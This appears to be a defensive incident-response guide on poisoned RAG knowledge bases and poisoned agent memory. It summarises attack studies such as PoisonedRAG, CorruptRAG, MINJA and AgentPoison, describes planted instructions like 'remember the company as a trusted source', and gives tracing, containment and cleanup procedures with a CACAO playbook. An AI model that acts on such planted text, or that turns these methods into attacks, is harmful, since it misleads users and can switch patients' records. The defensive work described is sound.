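A poisoning attack works only if the search retrieves a planted text for the attacker's chosen question and the text then steers the model's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG*. They picked 100 questions from each of three public collections, chose a false answer to each question, and planted five texts per question in the database. The system retrieved five texts for each answer. In the version below, the attacker could not read the database or query the search system or the model.

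| Collection | Texts in the database | False answers with PaLM 2 | False answers with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 92% |

A large database gave little protection because a planted text competes only with the few texts closest to the question. The attack also worked on a copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages.

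Meeting only one condition was not enough. On Natural Questions, the search always retrieved texts that only repeated the question, but they produced the false answer just 3% of the time. The search never retrieved texts built to control the model without resembling the question, and these succeeded 2% of the time. A plain false statement, with nothing added to get it retrieved, succeeded for 69% of the questions on Natural Questions and for all of them on HotpotQA, where the search found nearly every copy. Someone who writes a false warranty page may therefore need no special technique.

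These experiments used models that are now old. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini and got false answers to 96%, 98% and 86% of the questions in the same three collections. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which needs only one planted text per question. Attacks also work on graph-based RAG, which stores facts as a network of linked entities. The attack in *KEPo* (2026) invents a history in which the true fact changed into the false one. CorruptRAG similarly presents its false answer as the latest data, so reviewers should carefully check any new text that announces a change to a well-known fact. Legitimate updates look the same as these attacks, and only the owner of the information can tell the two apart.

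Most of this evidence concerns short factual questions and public text. *Divide and Doubt*, an attack study from September 2026, still uses two of the Wikipedia collections from the 2024 experiments. The success rates show that the attack is practical, but they don't predict how often it would work against a particular company's wiki used with a model released this autumn.

### Why published filters look better than they are

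Several research groups have built filters that check each retrieved chunk before it reaches the model, and many report near-perfect detection. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found a flaw in how researchers test these filters, which is that the published PoisonedRAG code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted text. A filter can learn to detect the copied question, but a real attacker can easily leave it out.

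Of the 21 published evaluations Kumar and Sahaym examined, at least eight used poisoned texts that contained the question. Another five used poisoned texts with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or a repeated passage. Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the question from the original planted texts and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93% of them. A filter called RAGuard, which had missed 19% of the poisoned texts, now missed 76%.

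A separate defence with the same name, described in *RAGuard* (2026), trains the search model on examples of poison. It offers at most partial protection against attackers who can compute how each word affects the search or the model. *RAGSentinel* (2026) cautions more generally that a defence that looks only at a text's wording relies on something the attacker controls. An operator choosing a filter should ask for its miss rate on poison that does not contain the question, and for the share of clean documents it blocks at the recommended setting. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report the second figure.

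### When the attacker changes only the tags

A poisoned entry need not contain a false sentence. *Poison-RAG* (Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia, 2025) describes an attack on a film recommender that changed only the films' tags, not their titles or genres. The goal was to push popular films down the recommendations and obscure ones up. The data covered 365 users and 3,079 films.

Pushing films down was easier than pushing them up. The hit rate measures how often the system recommended a film that suited the user. For popular films, it fell from 32% to 28% when each film received five tags chosen to fit it. For obscure films, it was supposed to rise but fell from 9% to under 5%. Applying tags from one common pool to the whole catalogue backfired, raising the hit rate for popular films to 44%.

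The effects were modest and the dataset small, but the study shows that responders should also check metadata, so the team needs old versions of tags, categories and dates as well as text. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) also altered recommendations by changing the text of item metadata, and it calls for robust checks on where such text came from. CoSAI's sample playbook for Poison-RAG checks only tags, not text. Demotion is also hard to notice because customers rarely complain about a product they were never shown. A weekly list of items that have dropped sharply in the search results would help.

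### Signs of a poisoned knowledge base

The rest of this section uses an invented example. An appliance retailer has a knowledge base of 40,000 chunks. An attacker uses an employee's stolen password to plant three chunks in the staff wiki. They state that customers may return any product within ten years, when the real limit is 30 days. Nobody notices the chunks for 11 days.

Random spot checks would probably not have helped. If the retailer had read 1,000 chunks chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the three would have been

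1 − (39,000 / 40,000)³ ≈ 7%

A better check tests both conditions before a new document goes live. Software can run a saved list of common questions and note which ones would retrieve any of the document's chunks. For those questions, it generates the answer with and without the document. If the answer changes on a sensitive subject, such as refunds, safety or bank details, a person reviews the document before it goes live. If a new page appears in the results for six of 500 saved questions, for example, the check needs 500 searches but only 12 generated answers. It will miss attacks on questions that are not on the list.

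Retrieval statistics can reveal other poisoned chunks. If the search also retrieves a chunk about returns for questions about descaling, delivery and job vacancies, the chunk may contain text written to match as many questions as possible. A legitimate chunk, such as the company's opening hours, may show the same pattern. A chunk aimed at one question will have ordinary statistics, but it may stand out by displacing a page that has ranked first for that question for years.

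The system can also compare the retrieved chunks and report contradictions. This is a reasonable way to find pages for a person to review, but too unreliable for blocking them. Kumar and Sahaym tested a filter that keeps the largest group of texts that don't contradict each other, and it wrongly removed 42% of the clean ones. Real knowledge bases contain old prices, regional rules and discontinued models, which can look like contradictions.

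User reports may be the first sign of poisoning, as in the retailer's case, where a customer who is refused a refund shows the cashier the assistant's answer. A report button should save the question, the full answer and the trace identifier, because the tracing methods below start from them.

### Tracing a bad answer to the text behind it

When the logs list the retrieved chunks, an analyst can usually read them all in a few minutes and confirm a suspicion with a replay test. Tracing software is more useful when there are many reports, or when other planted texts may rank just below the chunks the search returned.

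RAGForensics, from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, works in a loop:

1. Retrieve the five texts closest to the reported question.
2. Ask a language model, for each text, whether it pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. Set aside the texts that do, and search again.
4. Stop after finding five texts that do not.

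In tests with three attacks on three collections, it classified at least 97.4% of the texts correctly and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. The last step is to ask the original question again. If the wrong answer remains, the cause is probably not a planted text.

RAGOrigin is a later method from largely the same team, described in *Who Taught the Lie?*. It ranks the whole database by similarity to the question and feeds the texts to the model five at a time. It stops once the groups that don't reproduce the wrong answer are as numerous as those that do. Each text examined so far then gets three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question from the text, and how strongly the text makes that model expect the wrong answer. The scores use different scales, so RAGOrigin converts each into a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations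 above or below the average:

responsibility = (*z*(similarity) + *z*(question fit) + *z*(push towards the answer)) / 3

Finally, it splits the texts into two clusters by this number and treats those in the higher cluster as planted. One search took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

The two methods differ most on attacks that plant instructions and make the assistant refuse to answer. These are the results on Natural Questions:

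| Attack | Planted texts missed by RAGForensics | Attack success after its clean-up | Planted texts missed by RAGOrigin | Attack success after its clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | 61% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| BadRAG | 79% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Phantom | 79% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues explain that the planted instructions also mislead the language model that RAGForensics uses as a judge. RAGOrigin measures probabilities instead of relying on a model's stated judgment. It also searches beyond the five retrieved texts, and when the researchers limited it to those five, it missed up to 80% of the poisoned texts in some attacks.

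RAGCharacter, from *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), logs the evidence behind each answer, then masks small parts of it and replays the request to find the planted passage. An editor could then remove a single sentence from a long manual. *TracLLM* (2025) searches 50 retrieved texts for the ones responsible for an answer. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses the model's attention weights, internal numbers that indicate how much each part of the input contributed. A company that rents its model normally can't see these weights and would have to run the trace on an open-weight model.

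The high accuracy figures need some caution because Kumar and Sahaym list both RAGForensics and RAGOrigin among the methods tested on poison that contained the target question. Including the question directly raises RAGOrigin's question-fit score. This probably does not explain the whole result, because the third score alone classified at least 89% of the texts correctly. Neither method can trace attacks that cause random errors instead of a chosen answer, and RAGOrigin handles only single questions, not conversations.

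A trace also can't establish that somebody acted maliciously. RAGOrigin always produces two clusters, even if the database is clean, so the analyst should first ask the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error comes from the model. This check identified 97% of such errors in the researchers' test, but it can't distinguish poison from an honest mistake in an old manual. An attacker can also report a correct answer as false so that the team deletes a good document. A trace should therefore be enough to hide a chunk, but a person should check the provenance record and speak to the author before the team deletes it.

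### Containment

Three actions stop the false answers, and their order matters.

First, the team freezes ingestion from the affected source. Otherwise, the indexing program may run during the response and create chunks with new identifiers, which the next step would miss. Other sources can stay open unless the attacker had access to them too.

Second, the team hides the suspect chunks. The simplest way is to label each one "withheld" and have the search exclude chunks with that label. The chunks and their vectors stay in the index as evidence, and the team can restore a chunk withheld by mistake by removing its label. The search has to exclude withheld chunks before it picks the top five. If it filters afterwards, five planted chunks could fill every place and leave the model with no documents, and the model might then invent a returns policy. Many systems also run a keyword search alongside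 the vector index, or keep several copies of the index for speed, and the team must apply the label in all of them.

Third, the team saves a copy of the cached answers for the investigation, then clears them. If the team clears them while the poison can still be retrieved, the next question that retrieves it will fill the cache again. Some caches reuse an answer for any similarly worded question, so one false answer may reach people who asked something slightly different. If the cache does not record which chunks each answer used, the team has to empty it completely. The team also has to restart open conversations, because the model rereads the earlier false answer with each new message.

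### Removing the poison for good

The attacker may have planted more than the reports reveal. Starting from one confirmed chunk, the team can search for other text that shares something with it:

| Search for | What it finds | What it misses or wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
| The same account | Other edits with the stolen password | Includes the employee's own edits; misses a second account |
| The same source | Other pages from one website or folder | Misses poison in a different system |
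| The same hours | Edits through several accounts | Includes everything else changed at that time |
| Similar meaning | Reworded copies | Includes genuine pages on the subject |
| The same link, phone number or phrase | Poison on unrelated subjects | Misses texts with nothing in common |

A search for exact copies can miss planted texts. When Zou and colleagues filtered out duplicate texts as a defence, the attack's success rate did not change, because a language model had written each planted text separately. In the retailer's case, there were 96 edits from the stolen account in the 11 days, and the employee can go through them and mark the ones she doesn't recognise.

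A tracing tool run over the whole index would flag about 1,200 of the retailer's 40,000 chunks, nearly all of them clean, even if its false-alarm rate stayed at 3%. That rate may not hold, because the published rates apply only to the texts closest to one reported question.

Each planted text has to go from its original store as well as from the index. Otherwise it comes back:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
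| Monday, 10:00 | An analyst deletes the three chunks from the index, and the false answers stop |
| Monday, 15:00 | The assistant passes its tests, and the team closes the case |
| Tuesday, 02:00 | The nightly synchronisation finds three wiki pages with missing chunks and indexes them again |
| Tuesday, 08:15 | A customer learns that she has ten years to return her toaster |

Cleaning only the wiki can also fail, because some indexing programs add new and changed documents but ignore deletions, which leaves the poisoned chunks in the index indefinitely. The team should also look for exports, translations and summaries made from the poisoned page. In a graph-based system, the team should remove the facts and links that the system extracted from the document and stored separately.

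If the planted text is one paragraph in a genuine page, the editor restores the last good version, and the indexing program splits and embeds the entire page again. Replacing a single chunk is risky because neighbouring chunks often overlap by a sentence or two, so the next chunk may also contain part of the false paragraph. The new vectors must come from the same version of the embedding model as the rest of the index.

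The indexing program can store hashes of the removed texts and refuse to add any text that matches one. This stops only exact copies, so the source should stay frozen until somebody has closed the attacker's way in. The team can then run a full synchronisation on an isolated copy and search it for the planted statement before unfreezing the real system.

### Deleting chunks or restoring an older index

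The retailer could instead restore the copy of its index made just before the attack. If its staff legitimately change 150 chunks a day, the current index differs from that copy in 1,653 chunks, of which 1,650 are legitimate changes.

| | Delete the three chunks | Restore the index from 11 days ago |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text the team has found | Gone | Gone |
| Other planted text from those 11 days | Still there | Gone |
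| Planted text older than that | Still there | Still there |
| Genuine changes lost | None | 1,650 |
| If nobody cleans the wiki | The three chunks return | All 1,653 changes return, including the poison |

Restoring the old index makes sense when the attacker could write almost anywhere, or when the provenance records are missing or unreliable. In most other cases, selective removal does less damage, and the team can use the old copy for comparison. Reading all 1,653 differences at one minute each would take about 28 hours, but the team can start with the 96 edits from the stolen account and the chunks that mention returns or refunds. If the team restores the old index, it can use the same list of differences to bring back the genuine changes after review.

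### Counting the affected answers and correcting them

The team can use the retrieval log to measure how far the false policy spread from when the first planted chunk entered the index until the team hid the last one. The retailer's assistant gave 55,000 answers in that time.

The log contains the first planted chunk in 260 answers, the second in 171 and the third in 64. Adding these gives 495, but this counts some answers more than once, because 73 answers used exactly two of the chunks and five used all three:

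495 − 73 − (2 × 5) = 412 answers

The model may not have repeated the false policy every time it was retrieved, so the team reads the 412 answers. The team finds the ten-year limit in 287 answers, which went to 231 people. The other 125 gave the correct limit or were about something else.

The cache causes an undercount because a stored answer involves no new search, so its log entry may not list any chunks. Searching the text of all 55,000 answers for a return period in years finds another 38 false answers, which went to 34 people, six of whom were already on the list. This brings the total to 325 false answers and 259 people. The false answers make up about 0.6% of all answers and came from three chunks that made up less than 0.01% of the knowledge base.

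How to correct the answer depends on what each person may have done with it:

| Group | People | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who asked on a customer's behalf | 14 | Phone them the same day and find out whom they told |
| Customers who have since bought or returned something | 22 | Write individually, after the lawyers decide whether to honour the promise |
| Other customers with a known address | 171 | Send one short email with the correct limit |
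| Visitors who did not log in | 52 | Put a notice on the returns page and in the chat window |

The retailer should contact the 14 employees first because each may have repeated the answer to many customers, none of whom appear in the assistant's log. The message should state the correct rule plainly and say that the earlier answer was wrong. People who received one of the 125 harmless answers don't need a message. If the false text had concerned safety, such as which chemicals to use in a kettle, the retailer should have warned all 259 people immediately and refined the list later.

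### The CACAO steps special to this playbook

The fragment below contains the steps that are not in the playbook for prompt injection. It uses that playbook's definitions for the orchestration program, the security operations centre, the engineering team and the assistant's controls. The last identifier in the fragment points to a copy of that playbook's "Test and reopen" step.

```json
{
  "playbook_variables": {
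    "__case_id__": { "type": "string", "external": true },
    "__source_id__": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "The wiki, website or folder that held the planted text"
    },
    "__still_wrong__": { "type": "string", "value": "yes" }
  },
  "agent_definitions": {
    "group--1e7d90b5-46cf-4a3c-b8f2-60a9d5e3c714": {
      "type": "group",
      "name": "Customer support"
    }
  },
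  "workflow": {
    "action--91c3e5f7-0b2d-4a68-9e14-d7f05a8c6b32": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "List the suspect chunks",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Save the identifiers of all suspect chunks in case __case_id__:value. Answer with the identifier of their source.",
          "playbook_activity": "identify-indicators"
        }
      ],
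      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "out_args": ["__source_id__"],
      "timeout": 1800000,
      "on_completion": "action--4e8a07d1-f63c-4b95-8a2e-19c7b0f5d364"
    },
    "action--4e8a07d1-f63c-4b95-8a2e-19c7b0f5d364": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Freeze the source",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "http-api",
          "command": "POST /v1/ingestion/freeze?source=__source_id__:value HTTP/1.1",
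          "playbook_activity": "restrict-access"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "security-category--63e8d1b7-a04c-4f52-97e6-c5b90f2d8a14",
      "targets": ["http-api--b80d4f7e-61c9-4a25-9c3f-d4e7182a06b5"],
      "timeout": 60000,
      "on_completion": "while-condition--c60b9f25-8e17-4d3a-b7f4-52ea1d9083c6"
    },
    "while-condition--c60b9f25-8e17-4d3a-b7f4-52ea1d9083c6": {
      "type": "while-condition",
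      "name": "Repeat until the answer is right",
      "condition": "__still_wrong__:value == 'yes'",
      "on_true": "action--7ad51e08-3c9f-4264-a8b0-f4e96d2c17b5",
      "on_completion": "parallel--e3149ad8-7f5c-4b02-a6e1-8b90d4c7f25e"
    },
    "action--7ad51e08-3c9f-4264-a8b0-f4e96d2c17b5": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Hide the listed chunks",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "http-api",
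          "command": "POST /v1/chunks/withhold?case=__case_id__:value HTTP/1.1",
          "playbook_activity": "eliminate-risk"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "security-category--63e8d1b7-a04c-4f52-97e6-c5b90f2d8a14",
      "targets": ["http-api--b80d4f7e-61c9-4a25-9c3f-d4e7182a06b5"],
      "timeout": 60000,
      "on_completion": "action--2f90c7b6-e451-4d8e-9c37-a08b5f3e6d12"
    },
    "action--2f90c7b6-e451-4d8e-9c37-a08b5f3e6d12": {
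      "type": "action",
      "name": "Save and clear cached answers",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "http-api",
          "command": "POST /v1/cache/save-and-clear?case=__case_id__:value HTTP/1.1",
          "playbook_activity": "eliminate-risk"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "security-category--63e8d1b7-a04c-4f52-97e6-c5b90f2d8a14",
      "targets": ["http-api--b80d4f7e-61c9-4a25-9c3f-d4e7182a06b5"],
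      "timeout": 60000,
      "on_completion": "action--b85d3a14-69f0-4c7b-8e25-3d1c07fa94e6"
    },
    "action--b85d3a14-69f0-4c7b-8e25-3d1c07fa94e6": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Replay the reported question",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Replay the question 60 times. If any answer is wrong, add the responsible chunks to the case and answer yes. If all are right, answer no. If no chunk explains the error, mark this step as failed.",
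          "playbook_activity": "replay-test"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "out_args": ["__still_wrong__"],
      "timeout": 3600000,
      "on_completion": "end--05e7c2f9-a8b4-4163-9d0f-6c2be85a31d7"
    },
    "end--05e7c2f9-a8b4-4163-9d0f-6c2be85a31d7": { "type": "end" },
    "parallel--e3149ad8-7f5c-4b02-a6e1-8b90d4c7f25e": {
      "type": "parallel",
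      "name": "Clean up and correct the answers",
      "next_steps": [
        "action--6b2fd087-c1e9-4e54-b3a8-07f5e94c1da3",
        "action--38b7f5ce-904d-4a1f-a2d6-c7e30b6815f9"
      ],
      "on_completion": "action--5c09e2d7-b3f1-4886-9ae4-10d6f8c5b72e"
    },
    "action--6b2fd087-c1e9-4e54-b3a8-07f5e94c1da3": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Remove the text everywhere",
      "commands": [
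        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Search by account, source, time and meaning. Confirm each find with its owner. Remove it from the original store and the index, then re-embed the pages that remain.",
          "playbook_activity": "restore-data"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--0c95e6b8-fa12-4738-8d6e-a73b50d9f1e4",
      "timeout": 172800000,
      "on_completion": "action--f07c48e3-5da6-4912-8bf7-e61a2c90d5b4"
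    },
    "action--f07c48e3-5da6-4912-8bf7-e61a2c90d5b4": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Test the next synchronisation",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Run a full synchronisation on an isolated copy and search it for the planted statement. If it has returned, mark this step as failed.",
          "playbook_activity": "match-indicator"
        }
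      ],
      "agent": "group--0c95e6b8-fa12-4738-8d6e-a73b50d9f1e4",
      "timeout": 86400000,
      "on_completion": "end--a94e16b0-2d7c-4f85-90c3-b5d8f07e42a1"
    },
    "end--a94e16b0-2d7c-4f85-90c3-b5d8f07e42a1": { "type": "end" },
    "action--38b7f5ce-904d-4a1f-a2d6-c7e30b6815f9": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Correct the affected users",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
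          "command": "Get the list of false answers from the security team. Group the recipients and agree the wording with the lawyers.",
          "playbook_activity": "compose-content"
        },
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Send the corrections, starting with employees. Record who has received one.",
          "playbook_activity": "deliver-content"
        }
      ],
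      "agent": "group--1e7d90b5-46cf-4a3c-b8f2-60a9d5e3c714",
      "timeout": 172800000,
      "on_completion": "end--d16af4c3-0e98-4b27-8c5d-49f2a7e0b3c8"
    },
    "end--d16af4c3-0e98-4b27-8c5d-49f2a7e0b3c8": { "type": "end" }
  }
}
```

In the `while-condition` step, the analyst applies the idea behind RAGForensics by hand. Hiding one planted chunk may bring the next one into the top five, so the analyst hides, replays and looks again until the answer is right. The variable starts as "yes" so that the loop runs at least once. Sixty clean replays are enough to start the clean-up, but the final test before reopening needs more.

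The `parallel` step lets customer support send corrections while engineers are still searching the wiki. The playbook's metadata should list the types `mitigation`, `remediation` and `notification`. Because `notification` is listed, the file will fail a check if its author forgets to plan the corrections.

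## The playbook for poisoned memory

The triage playbook leads here when a false entry in the assistant's memory has changed its answers. As with a poisoned knowledge base, the team hides the false entry, removes it and tests the result. The investigation is different because the assistant wrote the entry itself, so there is no author to contact. The conversation that caused the entry may also have ended months ago, and often only one customer sees the effect.

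The assistant also uses old entries when it writes new ones. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the usual process, in which software fetches related memories and gives them, with the latest messages, to a language model that writes new facts and summaries. In one test, the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns. A false entry can therefore lead the model to repeat the claim in new entries with different wording, which remain after the team deletes the original.

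### What memory contains and how entries get there

| Memory | Example | Who may suffer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved preferences | "Prefers brand X descaler" | Usually one user | Only the user knows whether it is true |
| Records of past tasks, used as examples | The question, reasoning and actions from an earlier refund | Anyone with a similar request | A false record can look like good work |
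| Memory shared between users | Either of the above, in one common store | Every user | The attacker and the victim are different people |

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also covers procedures that an AI agent saves and later follows step by step. Some agents revise a procedure after each use and may build new steps around one that an attacker planted.

Dash and colleagues describe four ways a memory entry can be created. The input may contain an instruction to save something, or the system prompt may instruct the agent to save whatever seems important. The software may also summarise a conversation that has grown too long, or the agent may turn a finished task into a procedure. An investigator who searches the logs only for commands such as "remember this" will miss entries that the agent saved because a false statement seemed important.

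### MINJA and AgentPoison

MINJA lets an ordinary user poison an agent's memory without direct access to the memory store. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested it on agents that keep one shared memory of past questions and reasoning. The attacker asks about a patient and adds a false explanation, such as a claim that this patient's data is now under another patient's number. The agent uses the explanation in its reasoning and stores the result. The attacker then repeats the request with shorter and shorter explanations, until the stored question looks normal but the stored reasoning still switches the patients. When a doctor later asks about the same patient, the agent retrieves these records as examples and makes the same switch.

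For each target, the researchers mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones:

| Agent's task | Model | Attack questions that stored poison | Later questions misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, switched patients | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records, switched medicines | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Web shopping, switched products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Web shopping, switched products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
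| General knowledge questions | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages are 98.2% for storing and 76.8% for misleading. However, these memories started empty or with four legitimate records. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on one pair of patients with different starting conditions:

| Legitimate records at the start | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini misled | Llama 3.1 8B misled |
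|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 3 | about 7% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The legitimate records helped by taking up some of the few places in the model's input that the poison could have filled. This protection varies between systems. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, MINJA's success fell from 69% to 31% for switched patients but hardly changed for web shopping. The Llama agent stored almost all the poison even when it never acted on it, so correct answers do not prove that a memory is clean. Retrieving more records later could activate the poison.

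AgentPoison is an older attack that requires the ability to add records directly to the store. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) added 20 records to a driving agent's store of about 23,000, 4 to a question-answering agent's store of 10,000 and 2 to a hospital agent's store of about 700. The paper reports a poisoning rate below 0.1%, but the hospital agent's rate is nearer 0.3%. The agents retrieved only planted records for 81.2% of requests containing the trigger phrase. The abstract seems to use this retrieval figure for its attack success rate of over 80%, since only 62.6% of the attacks had the intended final effect. The models were GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

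### Attempts outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) described a marketing trick that it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. All were real businesses, including health and financial services and one security vendor. Free software for making the buttons is available.

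These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not report how many assistants saved the entry, and it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. The method still complicates investigations, because the instruction arrives in the user's own session and the log may record it as hers. An analyst should check whether she typed the prompt or opened it through a link.

Microsoft has published searches for finding emails and Teams messages with links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "citation". Another search identifies users who clicked these links. It makes sense to start there, since a link that nobody clicked cannot have changed a memory. Dash and colleagues also cite cases from 2025 that security researchers reported in Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock.

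### How one entry spreads

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) placed one instruction in a tool result and followed it through later tasks in five memory systems. In 18–40% of the later sessions that retrieved poison, depending on the system, the poison came at least partly from entries that the system wrote or rewrote after storing the original. The range was 37–63% after the researchers improved the wording of the attack. Deleting only the original entry would have left poison in those sessions.

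Yang and colleagues also tested memories that already held about 50 ordinary conversations. The poison affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in the Letta system, but in Memora 45% of task sequences still had at least one affected task. Waiting for the poison to fade is also unreliable. Without the earlier conversations, Letta's rate stayed at about 15% even after more than 30 sessions had passed since the attack.

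### Alerts and other defences

Two alert rules cover many attacks. The first flags any entry the assistant saves after reading a web page, email, file or message from another AI agent. The second flags entries with instruction-like wording, such as "always", "from now on" or "trusted source". *MemPoison* (2026) supports the first rule. It found that poisoned memory swayed ten agents in 55–67% of tests, and that content from tools and other agents did more harm than user input.

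For MINJA, a third rule can compare identifiers. If the question names one patient and the agent's database query names another, the software should refuse to save the record. It should also alert the team when one account asks a series of similar questions that get shorter each time.

Published defences have had mixed results:

| Defence | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, the most accurate of four injection detectors that Dash and colleagues tested | Caught 68% of poison and flagged 1% of harmless text | Caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary content |
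| Trust scores from a language model, tested by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues | With GPT-4o-mini, the agent saved none of 23 candidate entries | With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it saved 82, of which 54 were poisoned, all with a perfect score |
| Asking the user to confirm | Stops entries that she recognises as false | Some attacks wait for her to type an ordinary "yes" |

A confirmation box should therefore display the exact text of the memory entry. A-MemGuard, another defence, looks for memories that are inconsistent with the rest, but *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that it does not work for memories made up of separate facts, because these contain no reasoning to compare.

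For cleaning a memory after an attack, the best evidence favours records of where each entry came from. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, planted 30 false entries and scored seven recovery procedures:

score = [2 × (poison removed × genuine entries kept) / (poison removed + genuine entries kept)] × resistance to the poison's return

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, so both doing nothing and deleting everything score 0. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Detectors that used only the content scored 0.036. No automatic procedure removed a false instruction from an otherwise true entry without destroying the entry, so a person has to edit such entries. Munirathinam designed both the software and the test, and 30 entries is a small sample.

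### Tracing a false preference

Suppose a customer of the kettle manufacturer complains on 1 December that the assistant keeps recommending brand X descaler. The answer log lists the memory entry M1, and she says that she never expressed this preference. The team makes her memory read-only and copies it. The write log leads to a conversation on 3 October in which the assistant compared descalers and read a retailer's page with a hidden instruction. The team blocks the page, then looks for every entry that the assistant wrote with M1 in its input:

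| Entry | Saved | Text | Entry in the input | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3 October | Prefers brand X descaler | None | Delete |
| M2 | 10 October | Lives in a hard-water area and uses brand X | M1 | Keep the part about the water |
| M3 | 24 October | Example of a past task: added brand X to a filter order | M2 | Delete |
| M4 | 7 November | Repeat the October order every three months | M3 | Delete |
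| M5 | 10 October | Owns the 1.7-litre kettle | M1 | Keep |

The analyst finds M2 and M5 in the first round but clears M5 because it is unrelated to the false preference. M2 leads to M3, and M3 leads to M4. A fourth round finds nothing. A search for "brand X" would have missed M4, so another bottle would have arrived in January. *MemCut* (2026) found a similar problem when it studied how well memory systems forget secrets. In 12 of 16 configurations, facts that follow from a chain of relations were the most recoverable after clean-up, probably because their evidence did not share the wording of the deletion request.

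This method works only if the log records which entries were in the input at each write. The program that writes memories may fetch its own entries, separate from those used for the answer, so the log must include both sets. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that summaries often destroy these links between entries. If the links are missing, the analyst can read everything the system has saved for this customer since 3 October. That may take a few minutes for one person's preferences but is impractical for a large shared memory.

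### Selective deletion, restoration or a full reset

Suppose this customer has 60 entries, 22 of which date from 3 October or later, including M1 to M5.

| | Selective deletion | Restore the copy from before 3 October | Full reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected entries lost | None | 18 | 56 |
| Poison that may remain in memory | Derived entries the team missed | Entries older than the copy | None |
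| What the team needs | A complete write log, or time to read | A clean copy and the date of the attack | Neither |

The customer can rebuild lost preferences if she remembers them, but a company may not be able to recreate its shared examples of past tasks. An empty memory was also the easiest to poison in the retest of MINJA. After resetting a shared memory, the team should therefore add checked examples before reopening the service. A reset makes most sense for a user with few entries, or when nobody can tell which entries are genuine.

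People should choose what to delete, because AI agents are unreliable at cleaning their own memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model by giving agents with poisoned memories a general clean-up request. On average, the agents removed the poison in 86.3% of cases and kept every necessary memory in 62.5%, but did both in only 56.1%. The best combination did both in 93% of cases and the worst in 21%.

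The team should test the deletion commands before an incident. Munirathinam found that the memory system Cognee does not give outside software the identifiers needed to delete a single entry. In three of the five systems he tested, an expiry command with no conditions applied to every entry.

None of the three options removes the poison everywhere. Deleted text can remain in backups and index files, and *Forget the Lineage* found that version 2.2.1 of the memory program mem0 copies deleted text into a history table. These copies are harmless if the assistant cannot read them, but the team should label poisoned backups so that nobody restores one by mistake. Open sessions are a more immediate problem. The AI agent Hermes, for example, loads its memory when a session starts, so it keeps using a deleted entry until the session ends.

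### Testing the memory and telling users

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends checking that a deletion has removed the influence of the false content as well as the visible record. For the replay test, the team starts each run in a new session from the same copy of the cleaned memory, with writing disabled so that one run can't change the memory for the next. The test should include requests on other subjects, because Yang and colleagues found that poison meant for one application also affected tasks in others.

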